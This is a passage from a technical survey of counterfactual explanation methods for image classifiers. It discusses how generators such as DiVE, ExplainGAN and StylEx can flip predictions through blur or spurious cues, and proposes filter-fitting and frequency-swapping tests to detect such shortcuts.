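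*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues for auditing with an image that is close to the original and that the classifier assigns to the target class, since the most realistic image of that class is not necessarily the most informative. A slightly blurred scan could meet this standard.

An auditor could measure the effect of blur or tint without counterfactuals, but would first have to think of doing so. A generator can reveal a weakness that nobody was looking for. But people must be able to see and describe the change, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss peculiar patterns that only the classifiers use. They also warn that a change may appear often for reasons other than its effect on the classifier, such as the generator's own tendencies. If blurring is easy for a generator to produce, it could blur most of its images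 even if the classifier responds more strongly to something else.

### Trivial counterfactuals

Local changes can be uninformative too. If a counterfactual for a smile classifier adds a smile, the user learns only that the classifier detects smiles, which its developers built it to do. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such counterfactuals trivial. It prefers one that changes the person's skin colour, for instance, because that would expose a racial bias.

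Their method, DiVE, runs a separate search for each image. An autoencoder first compresses the image x to a code z, and its training encourages each number in the code to stand for a separate property of the face. DiVE then looks for several changes ε₁, …, εₙ to the code, which a decoder D turns into counterfactual images. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{CF}}(\tilde{x}_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\|x - \tilde{x}_i\|_1 + \gamma\,\|\varepsilon_i\|_1\bigr) \;+\; \alpha\, L_{\text{div}}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = D(z + \varepsilon_i)$$

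L_CF is low when the classifier gives the desired answer. The middle term keeps the image close to the original and limits how many numbers in the code change. L_div is high when the changes to the code point in similar directions, so minimizing it pushes the counterfactuals to differ from each other.

These terms alone could still produce several versions of the same smile. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each number z_j in the code influences the classifier, using the Fisher information. For a classifier with two classes and output probability p, this works out as the average of

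$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}\right)^2$$

The numbers with the most influence probably describe the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. In the most successful version of DiVE, a clustering algorithm groups numbers that jointly influence the classifier, and each counterfactual may change only one group. One counterfactual can still alter the smile, but the others must change something else.

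Rodríguez and colleagues counted non-trivial counterfactuals by checking the true attribute with a second network, trained on different and much more plentiful data. A counterfactual succeeds if it changes the explained classifier's prediction but not the second network's. For a classifier of young and old faces, 51.07 per cent of the counterfactuals from this version of DiVE succeeded, compared with 5.12 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration. Without the Fisher information the figure was 43.51 per cent, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

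They also trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't. When DiVE turned unsmiling faces into smiling ones, it changed the person's apparent gender in 22 per cent of cases. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the classifier's actual bias at 75 per cent, so DiVE found the bias but greatly understated it. Progressive Exaggeration changed the gender in 12 per cent of cases.

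Under the success criterion, a blurred face that still has its grin counts as a non-trivial explanation if the explained classifier labels it "not smiling" and the second network still labels it "smiling". An adversarial example that fooled only the explained classifier would also count. The 51 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many biases were discovered, and a method that avoids trivial counterfactuals could be more prone to explainer shortcuts.

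Trivial counterfactuals also have some value. A sound smile classifier should produce them, and a developer who has just removed a spurious cue would want to see the mouth change again. But they don't prove that the classifier is sound, because a classifier that responds to smiles may also respond to gender.

### Four questions about a whole-image change

Whether a whole-image change is a true explanation depends on whether the change itself flips the decision, the property varies in real data, the change separates one feature from the others, and a user can predict new decisions from it.

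Two hypothetical classifiers show how the answers can differ. One detects lung disease in scans from two hospitals. It has learned to treat sharpness as a sign of disease because the hospital with the sharper kernel has sicker patients. The other detects smiles from the mouth and the creases around the eyes, in studio portraits that are all equally sharp. A generator blurs one image for each classifier, and the prediction changes from "diseased" to "healthy" for the scan and from "smiling" to "not smiling" for the portrait.

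| Question | Blurred lung scan | Blurred portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Does the blur itself cause the flip? | Yes | Yes |
| Does sharpness vary in the data? | Yes, between hospitals | Hardly at all |
| Does the blur separate one feature from the others? | Not in this scan, but a scan with no sign of disease can settle it | No, it smears the mouth and the creases together |
| Can a user predict new decisions from it? | Yes, from the sharpness of the scan | No |

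The first question is whether the visible change caused the new class. The new class alone doesn't show this, because an invisible change might have caused it while the blur was only a by-product. DeGrave and colleagues answered the question for the pink tint with a recolouring experiment, at least for the tint's effect on the score.

Whether the portrait classifier's weakness on blurred images matters in practice depends on where people use it. It would matter in a phone app, where many of the photographs would be blurred. The blurred portrait would then be a useful warning about the app, but it still wouldn't mean that the classifier uses focus to recognise smiles.

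The third question is the hardest, even for the lung scan. Blurring it removes the kernel's sharpness but also softens any small nodules, so if the classifier's answer changes, that one scan can't show which of the two mattered. Sharpening a healthy scan with no nodules avoids this problem. If the answer changes to "diseased", the classifier must be responding to sharpness or to something that always comes with it, such as noise. Sharpening an unsmiling portrait with no creases around the eyes should not change the answer to "smiling". Real scans allow a similar comparison without a generator. *Convolutional Neural Network Addresses the Confounding Impact of CT Reconstruction Kernels* used smooth and sharp versions of scans from 32 lung cancer patients.

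For the fourth question, suppose the lung classifier's answers follow the kernel in 90 of 100 new scans. Someone who learned this from the counterfactual would predict those 90 answers correctly. A user who concluded from the portrait that sharpness determines the answer would expect every sharp photograph to be classified as "smiling", and if half the people in the collection smile, that prediction would be right only about half the time.

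### User studies

The fourth question needs tests with people. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant one, which compared counterfactuals with "alterfactuals". An alterfactual changes an image as much as possible without changing the classifier's answer or the image's distance from the decision boundary. For a loan application, it would show the applicant that the decision would be the same whatever her gender.

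Mertes and colleagues trained generators to make counterfactuals and alterfactuals for a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The counterfactuals added or removed the boot's shaft, for example, while the alterfactuals changed the colour of the shoe or the width of the shaft. The 131 participants, aged 18 to 29, saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. They then predicted the classifier's answers for eight shoes, four of which it had misclassified.

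People who saw alterfactuals predicted better than those who saw only counterfactuals (p = 0.042, a medium effect), as did people who saw both kinds (p = 0.006). Both groups also predicted better than people who saw no explanation. Mertes and colleagues report no significant advantage for counterfactuals alone over no explanation. This is disappointing for ordinary counterfactuals, although the test was narrow, with only eight pictures of shoes.

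The groups didn't differ significantly when asked which features were relevant in general. Even people without explanations did well on this, perhaps because people already know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. In an earlier study by the same researchers, with an invented classifier that used numbers instead of images, alterfactuals improved people's knowledge of relevant features but not their predictions. Satisfaction was almost the same for all three kinds of explanation, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

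The success of alterfactuals suggests that whole-image changes could also show which features are irrelevant to a decision. If a filter alters many features and the score stays the same, none of them matters to that decision over the range tested, unless their effects cancel out. If the class flips instead, the flip can't be attributed to any particular feature. A doctor would therefore learn more from a lung scan that keeps its score at every level of sharpness than from a blurred scan that changes class.

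No published study seems to have tested whether people can predict a classifier's decisions from blurred counterfactuals. Other user studies test different things. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* counterfactuals for retinal images, for instance, eye specialists could hardly tell the counterfactuals from real scans. A user may see realistic images and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do next.

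### Repairing classifiers with counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also help to correct a classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues, whose blond-hair classifier responded to makeup, call their method counterfactual knowledge distillation. An explainer makes counterfactuals, and a teacher decides whether the relevant feature has really changed. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is added to the training data with its original label. For example, a face that has lost its makeup but is still blond is added as "blond". The classifier is then retrained on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

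They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and spurious cue and averaged the four results. A classifier that relied only on the cue would get two groups right and two wrong, averaging 50 per cent. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, they arranged the training data so that the hospital almost always matched the diagnosis. The original classifier scored 55.3 per cent and the repaired one 78.7 per cent. A rival method reached 81.3 per cent, but Bender, Delzer and colleagues had given it labels showing which images contained the cue. The blond-hair classifier improved from 72.7 to 79.1 per cent.

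In another case, a classifier used size as a cue to distinguish two stages of follicles in rat ovaries. Biologists tell the stages apart by their layers of cells, but later-stage follicles are usually larger, and size alone would correctly classify 82 per cent of the 1,507 images. Counterfactuals for the original classifier changed the follicle's size, while those for the repaired classifier changed the cells inside. Accuracy rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent after the repair.

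In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer with a real problem may not have such data. On a simple artificial dataset, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing.

A successful repair of this kind doesn't prove that the blurred counterfactual was a true explanation. A teacher will label a blurred grin "smiling" whether the classifier had learned softness as a cue or just couldn't detect the creases once they were blurred. Training on such images should make the classifier less sensitive to blur in either case.

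Average accuracy after repair depends heavily on the choice of explainer. The explainer SCE comes from Bender and colleagues' earlier study of what counterfactuals should achieve.

| Task and spurious cue | No repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (cue: background brightness) | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiles (cue: copyright tag) | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
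| Tissue (cue: hospital) | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE keeps pixel changes to a minimum. It worked as well as SCE when the cue was a small tag in the corner, but brought no improvement when the cue covered the background or the whole slide. Bender, Delzer and colleagues attribute the older explainers' failures partly to a preference for features that occupy few pixels, along with poor convergence and too little variety. FastDiME succeeded with the squares, so the size of the cue doesn't fully account for the failures. Still, the results for ACE suggest that a heavy penalty on pixel changes can also prevent an explanation generator from revealing that a classifier relies on a scanner or a stain.

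## Tests on the change itself: fixed filters, frequency bands and masks

An auditor can test whether a visible blur flipped the class by splitting the generator's change into parts and running the classifier being explained on each separately. This requires only the original images, the counterfactuals and a way to run the classifier.

### Fitting one filter to many counterfactuals

Suppose a generator has flipped the class of 500 colour photographs, each 128 by 128 pixels and none from its training set. The auditor can then proceed as follows.

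1. Take 250 of the pairs and find the single filter k that best turns the originals x into their counterfactuals x', by minimising the sum of ‖x' − k∗x‖² over the pairs. The star means applying the filter.
2. In each of the other 250 pairs, split the change into the part that the filter reproduces and a remainder:

$$x' - x = (k * x - x) + (x' - k * x)$$

3. Run the classifier on k∗x, which contains only the filter's part of the change, and count the flips.
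4. Run the classifier on x + (x' − k∗x), which contains only the remainder, and count the flips again.

Step 1 is an ordinary linear regression, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels around it. A 9 by 9 filter that also mixes the three colour channels and adds a constant has 732 weights, and 250 photographs provide about 12 million output values to fit them. Such a filter can reproduce a moderate blur or sharpening, a change of contrast or brightness, and a tint. If the generator blurs some photographs more than others, a single filter can't reproduce the change, and the auditor should also fit a separate filter to each photograph.

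It helps to record how much of the change the filter accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x' - k * x\|^2}{\sum \|x' - x\|^2}$$

The comparison has to be with the change, not the whole image, because a counterfactual usually resembles its original, so even a filter that does nothing would reproduce most of the counterfactual.

Step 4 subtracts the filter's part of the change. Inverting the filter would be riskier because it can amplify noise. Undoing a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, for example, would multiply noise that repeats every 4 pixels by about 140.

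### Swapping frequency bands

The auditor can also split both images by spatial frequency. Let L(x) be a blurred copy of x, which holds the low frequencies, and let H(x) = x − L(x) hold the high ones. Exchanging the bands gives two hybrid images:

$$L(x') + H(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(x) + H(x')$$

If L(x) + H(x') flips the class and L(x') + H(x) doesn't, the fine detail of the counterfactual carries the flip.

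In the nine-pixel row with the bright bar, for example, blurring lowered the edge score from 0.5 to 0.1875, below the threshold of 0.3. If L is the same blur, the hybrid with the counterfactual's low frequencies scores 0.387 and stays "bar", while the hybrid with the counterfactual's high frequencies scores 0.277 and becomes "plain".

When both hybrids flip the class, or neither does, the scores are more informative than the classes. A fair way to divide the credit between the bands is to average the effect of swapping each band first and the effect of swapping it second. In the row, swapping the high band lowers the score by 0.223 if it is swapped first and by 0.199 if it is swapped second, an average of 0.211. The whole change lowers the score by 0.3125, so the high band accounts for about two thirds of it. The same averaging works for the filter and the remainder.

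### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses three hypothetical generators for a smile classifier. Generator A blurs every photograph, and the blur changes the class. Generator B's architecture loses detail, so it also softens every photograph, but the class changes because of a faint pattern that it adds to each one. Generator C draws a closed mouth. All the figures below are invented percentages.

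| | A: blur | B: blur and faint pattern | C: closed mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pixel change that the filter reproduces | 96 | 93 | 4 |
| Flips from the filter alone | 91 | 7 | 1 |
| Flips from the remainder alone | 3 | 94 | 98 |
| Flips with the counterfactual's low frequencies | 2 | 1 | 62 |
| Flips with the counterfactual's high frequencies | 95 | 96 | 35 |

In B, the filter reproduces nearly all of the pixel change but flips almost no predictions, so the blur is a by-product. Judging by the size of the change alone would wrongly identify it as the cause of the flips. Swapping frequency bands gives nearly the same result for A and B, because a blur and a faint pattern of fine detail both alter the high frequencies. The filter test hardly separates B from C. The two tests are therefore worth running together.

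A result like A's shows that the blur causes the flip, but not whether the blur is an explainer shortcut or a true global cue like the pink tint in the skin photographs.

### Which steps have precedents

No published paper seems to have fitted a filter to an explanation generator's outputs and tested the two parts separately. Those steps combine standard signal processing with extra runs of the classifier. Warnecke and Rieck also learned a single filter for many images, but they trained it to cause errors rather than to imitate a generator.

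Band swapping has a close precedent in work on detecting AI-generated images. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, studied which cues such a detector uses. They added noise to real photographs and had a diffusion model reconstruct them. The copies looked the same as the originals, but the more noise the model had to remove, the more the detector's output shifted towards "fake". By swapping frequencies between photographs and copies, they found that the detector relied mainly on low to middle frequencies. Most earlier work had looked for traces of generation in the high frequencies, so a guess based on that work would have picked the wrong band.

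As a control, Cozzolino and colleagues also passed real photographs through a diffusion model's autoencoder without regenerating them. The share that the detector recognised as real fell only from 97.9 to 95.5 per cent. An equivalent control for an explanation generator would encode and decode each photograph without editing it and count how many change class.

Several papers have mixed the frequency bands of unrelated pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) describes 1,200 grey images that each combine the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another, to test which band a model relies on. *HybridAugment++* (2023) trains classifiers on such mixtures, labelled by their low frequencies, to reduce the classifiers' dependence on fine detail. It separates the bands with a Gaussian blur and notes that a Fourier transform would also work. *Are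 Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) gives the Fourier version, which keeps only the frequencies inside a rectangle. This abrupt cutoff tends to leave ripples beside strong edges, and a classifier might respond to the ripples, so the Gaussian is safer here.

The result also depends on where the auditor divides low from high frequencies. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) tests six classifiers on images that combine the low band of one fruit with the high band of another, made with seven cutoffs. Which fruit the models named depended on the cutoff. An auditor should therefore repeat the swap at several cutoffs and report all the results.

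A simpler check for generators that treat every image alike is to compare the distances between images before and after the change. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports this check on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. Counterfactuals from the GAN GANterfactual were much closer to one another than the original images were, which the paper takes as evidence that the GAN "has learned a simple shortcut". This is one of the few published observations of a shortcut in an explanation generator.

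The shortcut was probably not a blur, at least in the brain scans. A blur brings images closer together, because it weakens every frequency in the difference between them or leaves it unchanged, but it also keeps each image fairly near its own original. The GAN's brain scans were further from their originals, in pixel distance, than 99 per cent of randomly paired scans in the dataset are from each other. The GAN ran with its default settings, so poor training may be part of the reason. The check on distances between images would miss a universal perturbation, because adding one fixed pattern to every image leaves the ordinary pixel distances between them unchanged.

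### ExplainGAN's mask

None of these tests shows where in the picture the change matters. In *ExplainGAN*, Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) argue that if every pixel changes, even slightly, nobody can tell which changes influenced the classifier. They designed a generator that has to mark the pixels it changes.

ExplainGAN works with classifiers that have two classes. An encoder turns the image x into a code, and a decoder turns the code into three outputs: a reconstruction of x, a transformed image t of the opposite class, and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask then combines the original and the transformed image into a composite,

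$$C(x) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the composite keeps the original pixel, and where m is 1 it takes the new one. The term of the loss that rewards a flip uses the composite, so a change outside the mask can't help to flip the class.

Four penalties shape the mask:

$$\|(1-m) \odot (x - t)\|^2, \qquad \max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}|m|,\, \kappa\right), \qquad |\nabla m|, \qquad \|\min(m,\, 1-m)\|$$

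The consistency penalty makes t agree with x outside the mask. The size penalty grows with the average mask value over the n pixels, but it is constant when that average is below κ, so shrinking the change to one or two pixels does not lower it further. The smoothness penalty counts transitions in the mask and favours compact regions over scattered dots. The last penalty pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1.

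The penalty on intermediate values is needed to prevent global changes. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the generator sets the mask to 0.1 everywhere. The composite then moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards t, which could be a heavily blurred copy of x. The size and smoothness penalties are both at their minimum, so only the consistency penalty and the penalty on intermediate values discourage this solution.

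On CelebA, Samangouei and colleagues show masks that cover little more than the glasses or the moustache, including one that leaves out a strand of hair lying across the glasses. They also collected 72,000 ultrasound images of the heart from five views and trained a classifier to distinguish two-chamber views from four-chamber views. They concluded from the masks that the classifier relied mostly on the right ventricle and the outline of the sac around the heart, but not on the right atrium. A doctor could check this finding, although it rests on looking at examples.

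They also treated the masks as heatmaps, replaced the marked segments with noise, and measured how far the classifier's score moved. ExplainGAN was compared with five attribution methods on two datasets at three thresholds, and it had the largest effect in three of the six comparisons. A method that covers parts of the image one at a time had the largest effect in two, and the widely used Grad-CAM did in one.

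### The substitutability test

Samangouei and colleagues proposed another measure, substitutability. They replace real training images with generated ones, retrain the classifier and test it on real images. If the original classifier scores 90 per cent and the retrained one 45, the generated images are 50 per cent substitutable. The table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy on the ultrasound images. A classifier trained on real images scores 99.7 per cent.

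| Source of the generated images | Two-chamber images replaced | Four-chamber images replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 94.0 | 64.0 | 84.1 |
| ExplainGAN without reconstruction | 94.5 | 83.9 | 96.1 |
| ExplainGAN without mask | 93.9 | 97.3 | 95.1 |
| ExplainGAN | 95.5 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| ExplainGAN, composite images | 91.4 | 95.6 | 91.4 |

CycleGAN and ExplainGAN differ most in the four-chamber column, where CycleGAN reaches 64 per cent and ExplainGAN 94.2 per cent. They differ by only 1.5 points when the two-chamber images are replaced.

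The test doesn't measure locality. The version without a mask scores 97.3 per cent in the four-chamber column, better than the full model, and does slightly worse than it in the other two. The composites, the only images whose changes are strictly confined to the mask, do worse than the full model's transformed images in two of the three columns. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness to the explained classifier. It compares the retrained classifier's predictions with the true labels, so a generator that never used the explained classifier could score very well.

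Even so, the test would probably catch a generator that only blurs. If all the unsmiling faces in a training set were replaced with blurred pictures of people who are still smiling, the retrained classifier would learn that sharp means "smiling" and blurred means "not smiling". Tested on real, sharp photographs, it would label every face "smiling" and be right about half the time. It would do much better if unsmiling faces in the data did tend to be blurrier.

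Something similar may explain CycleGAN's 64 per cent. If the generator leaves a trace on every image it makes, and only one class consists of generated images, the retrained classifier can learn the trace instead of the anatomy. When both classes are generated, the trace no longer separates them, and accuracy does recover to 84.1 per cent. This explanation is a guess, and Samangouei and colleagues don't discuss it.

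Results varied on other data. Handwritten digits were almost perfectly substitutable, but for coats and pullovers one set of composites gave 69.1 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for real images.

### Copying original pixels back

A mask can also be computed after the counterfactual is made. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest region whose change flips the classifier's answer. They make a counterfactual with a CycleGAN trained without the classifier, and keep it if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.8. Then they copy pixels from the original back into the counterfactual until the classifier returns to its original answer.

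Eckstein and colleagues decide which pixels to copy first by adapting existing attribution methods, many of which compare an image with a neutral reference, usually a black picture. They use the counterfactual as the reference instead, so the heatmap shows which differences between the two images matter to the classifier. They turn the heatmap into a series of growing masks and plot the recovery in the original class's score against mask size. The area under this curve ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a small region restores most of the score.

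The tests covered handwritten digits, two sets of artificial shapes, and electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses. From the synapse images, a network can identify which chemical messenger a synapse releases, which human experts can't do. The best heatmaps scored 0.79 on the synapses, compared with 0.41 for random heatmaps and 0.63 for subtracting the counterfactual from the original. On the digits, subtraction matched the best method at 0.84. A difference image is therefore a reasonable guide for simple pictures but a poor one for pictures full of texture.

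This method could make a blurred counterfactual informative. In the nine-pixel row, copying two sharp pixels back into the blurred version, one on each side of the bar's left edge, raises the score from 0.1875 to 0.344 and restores the answer "bar". No single pixel is enough. The whole row changed, but this result suggests that the blur changed the answer through its effect on the edges. For the blurred portrait, the auditor could copy back the sharp mouth, eyes and background in turn. If restoring the creases around the eyes brought back "smiling" and restoring the background didn't, the blur must have worked by smearing the creases. Nobody seems to have tried this on blurred counterfactuals.

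Eckstein and colleagues' own version doesn't scale to many classes, because it needs a CycleGAN for every pair of classes, or 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The classes also have to look alike, because a CycleGAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a convincing tree. And since they discard failed translations, the remaining images may not be typical. But copying pixels back works with counterfactuals from any source.

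### Choosing the region first

Most recent work that restricts location settles on a region while making the image or before. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, start from a picture of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul, another bird. The method had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could say why the answer changed. They propose to fix a region R and to accept only images that satisfy

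$$F(x') = y \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - R) \odot x' = (1 - R) \odot x$$

where y is the target class. A network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs redraws the region, and the classifier's gradient steers it towards the target. The region can come from a heatmap, from a program that finds a named object, or from a user with a brush.

When automatically chosen regions covered 10 per cent of the image, 94.7 to 100 per cent of the counterfactuals reached the target, depending on the pair of classes. Sobieski and colleagues then randomly paired images with irregular masks that did not depend on the image content or the classifier. Flip rates were still 87.6 to 96.9 per cent with masks covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image, and 92.2 to 99.6 per cent with masks covering 20 to 30 per cent.

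They present this as a sign that their method is versatile, which it is for a user who wants to test a particular region, but it weakens what anyone can conclude from a flip. If redrawing almost any region changes the prediction, a successful edit to the head shows that new content there is enough to produce "bulbul", not that the original head was why the classifier predicted "jay". In one of their examples, changing either the paws or the snout turns a cat into a tiger. A user who tried only the snout might well conclude that the classifier relies on snouts. Sobieski and colleagues hope that fixing the region will reduce confirmation bias, but that bias can also affect which region a user chooses.

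Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, edit a compressed version of the image and set the classifier's gradient to zero outside a region taken from a heatmap of the original class. This is meant to prevent a shortcut in which small changes all over the picture can bring the search to the target class before anything has visibly changed. Without those changes, the search needs more steps and has to alter the region more. In a test on 100 images, raising the heatmap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which shrinks the region, reduced the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class from 100 to 95 per cent.

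When a compressed image is edited, decompression also slightly alters the pixels outside the edited region. Luu and colleagues retrain the decoder for each image to limit this, but small differences remain. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pastes the original pixels back at the end. It also updates the region at each of 20 steps, using a Grad-CAM heatmap. For smiles, it keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels, reduces these to the largest connected patch and widens it slightly. At every step the classifier receives the original photograph with this patch inserted, much like ExplainGAN's composite, so blurring the rest of the picture does not help change the prediction.

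These restrictions hardly affect how often the methods succeed. On the smile task, Zeng and colleagues report flip rates of 99.6 per cent for CLEAR, 99.4 for MaskDiME (Guo and colleagues) and 98.9 for the method of Sobieski and colleagues, compared with 97.0 for DiME, which can change the whole image. Oueslati and colleagues also confine changes with a mask, which they compute from gradients.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a method that uses no generator. It starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan labelled diseased, in which a separate program has already identified a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. The method then takes a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at a place that a doctor can choose, and moves its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set. If the class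 doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle. The best version succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin photographs within fairly tight limits on visible change. Because the method trains no generator, it avoids the risk of a generator learning one shortcut for every image, but a small patch of altered brightness may be as uninformative to a doctor as a blur.

### The cost of a mask

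A mask rules out global explanations, such as a tint across a whole skin photograph, even when they are correct. The generator will probably still find a local edit that changes the classifier's decision, since Sobieski and colleagues flipped the decision for most images using random masks. If a classifier relies on the scanner's settings, a masked method may well produce a convincing local edit and hide the real cue. An auditor who suspects a global cue should also run the generator without the mask.

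Choosing the region from a heatmap adds another risk, because the heatmap may be wrong. On the synapse images, Eckstein and colleagues' score for ordinary Grad-CAM was 0.28, lower than for random heatmaps. That is a single dataset, and Grad-CAM scored 0.80 on one of the artificial datasets. A poor heatmap needn't reduce the flip rate, so a high flip rate is no evidence that the method picked the right region.

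A mask also doesn't control what happens inside it. A generator can blur only the mouth, or add an invisible pattern there, and a viewer will see a small, neat region and assume that its content explains the decision. The filter and frequency tests still work if the auditor applies them only inside the mask and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Their results need the same care as before, because blur could be a good explanation for an age classifier's decision. Luu and colleagues' counterfactuals smooth the skin to turn an old face into a young one, and a filter that blurred only the cheeks might do the same.

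## Whether requiring realistic images prevents the shortcut

Most explanation methods require the counterfactual to look like real data, rather than restricting where the image may change. This requirement removes much pixel noise but protects less well against blur, because many real photographs are slightly blurry. CelebA includes "blurry" among the 40 attributes it records for every face.

### Why a blurred photograph can pass as real

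One formal version of the requirement is that the probability density of real images must exceed a small constant at the counterfactual. The simplest statistical model of photographs treats an image as a sum of wavy patterns whose strengths a_k vary independently along bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations s_k. (Average brightness, which a blur leaves unchanged, is the exception.) The logarithm of the density is then

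$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{s_k^2}$$

Pixel noise usually strengthens the fine patterns, for which s_k is small in photographs, so it lowers the density sharply. A Gaussian blur multiplies every a_k by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can only raise the density. Real photographs have far more structure than this model, but the model shows that a density threshold can exclude noise and still admit any amount of blur.

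A GAN's discriminator offers better protection, because it learns from whole collections of images. If a generator heavily blurred every photograph, while only one real photograph in twenty was blurred, the discriminator would soon learn to classify blurred images as generated. Mild blur is harder to detect. Suppose the sharpness of real photographs follows a bell curve, and the generator lowers it by half a standard deviation in every image. A discriminator that used only sharpness would be right at most 60 per cent of the time.

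### GANs trained with the classifier

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, divide the classifier's output, a probability between 0 and 1, into equal steps. Their generator receives a photograph and the desired step, and running through all the steps produces a series that crosses the decision boundary. The images must look real, the classifier's output must match the request, and the change must be reversible. *DISSECT* (2021), which uses the method as a baseline, gives these terms for the match and for the case where no change is requested:

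$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\alpha \,\|\, f(G(x, \alpha))\bigr), \qquad \|x - G(x, f(x))\|_1$$

Here α is the requested probability, and KL measures the mismatch between two probabilities. Neither term penalises the distance between a photograph and its counterfactual. The generator only has to be able to undo the change, and sharpening can largely undo a mild blur. If the classifier is sensitive to blur, gradually widening the blur could also produce a convincing series of images.

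The discriminator receives the step along with the image, which can weaken the protection further. Suppose 5 per cent of real photographs are soft, and a smile classifier labels half of the sharp photographs "not smiling" but 90 per cent of the soft ones, because blur hides the creases around the eyes. Soft photographs then make up 8.7 per cent of the "not smiling" class and only 1.0 per cent of the "smiling" class. The discriminator therefore learns to tolerate more blur in the "not smiling" class, which is also the class that blurring moves images towards.

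Singla and colleagues' experiments show that their generator changed at least one relevant feature other than sharpness. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, they measured the heart before and after each change. Hearts grew in the "diseased" counterfactuals and shrank in the "healthy" ones. The hearts in the "healthy" counterfactuals did not differ significantly in size from real healthy hearts, but those in the "diseased" counterfactuals did differ from real diseased ones. Blurring alone would not have changed the heart's size, though the measurements can't show whether sharpness changed too.

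Another test used a smile classifier trained on data in which everyone who smiled was male. When the generator removed a smile, it also changed the person's apparent gender in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data. When it added a smile, the two classifiers' rates differed by only 5 percentage points. The GAN's realism requirement therefore did not stop the generator from changing a spurious cue, at least one that is common in real faces.

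StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), breaks the change into separate attributes. It trains an encoder together with StyleGAN2, a GAN with many internal "style" numbers that often control one visible property each. The generator receives the classifier's output as an input, and the loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and for its reconstruction. After training, a search changes each style number across many images and keeps the one that raises the classifier's score for the target class most on average. It then sets aside the images whose scores that number strongly affects and repeats the search on the rest.

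The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images whose class flipped when up to ten style numbers were changed.

| Classifier | GAN trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Perceived age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Swelling of the retina | 0.0 | 100 |

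Including the classifier hardly matters for faces but is essential for retinas, where the signs of disease are small and subtle. Without it, the GAN generated only "healthy" retinas.

A style number that softens the whole picture could easily have a large average effect, so the search might well select it. But StylEx can show each number's effect separately, so the user would see the picture soften while nothing else changed. That is much easier to interpret than a blur mixed with other edits. In a user study, every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the top attribute for perceived age, and a blur should be about as easy to name.

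### Searching the code of a generative model

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, keep the classifier out of training altogether. They train an autoencoder, with encoder E, code z and decoder D, on four large collections of chest X-rays. To explain a classifier f, they shift the code along its gradient and decode the result:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad D(z_\lambda) - D(z) \approx \lambda \, J J^{\top} \nabla f$$

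The second formula follows from the chain rule for small λ. J lists how much each pixel changes with each number in the code, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an ordinary attack would follow directly. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes the parts of that gradient that the decoder can't produce, including most pixel noise.

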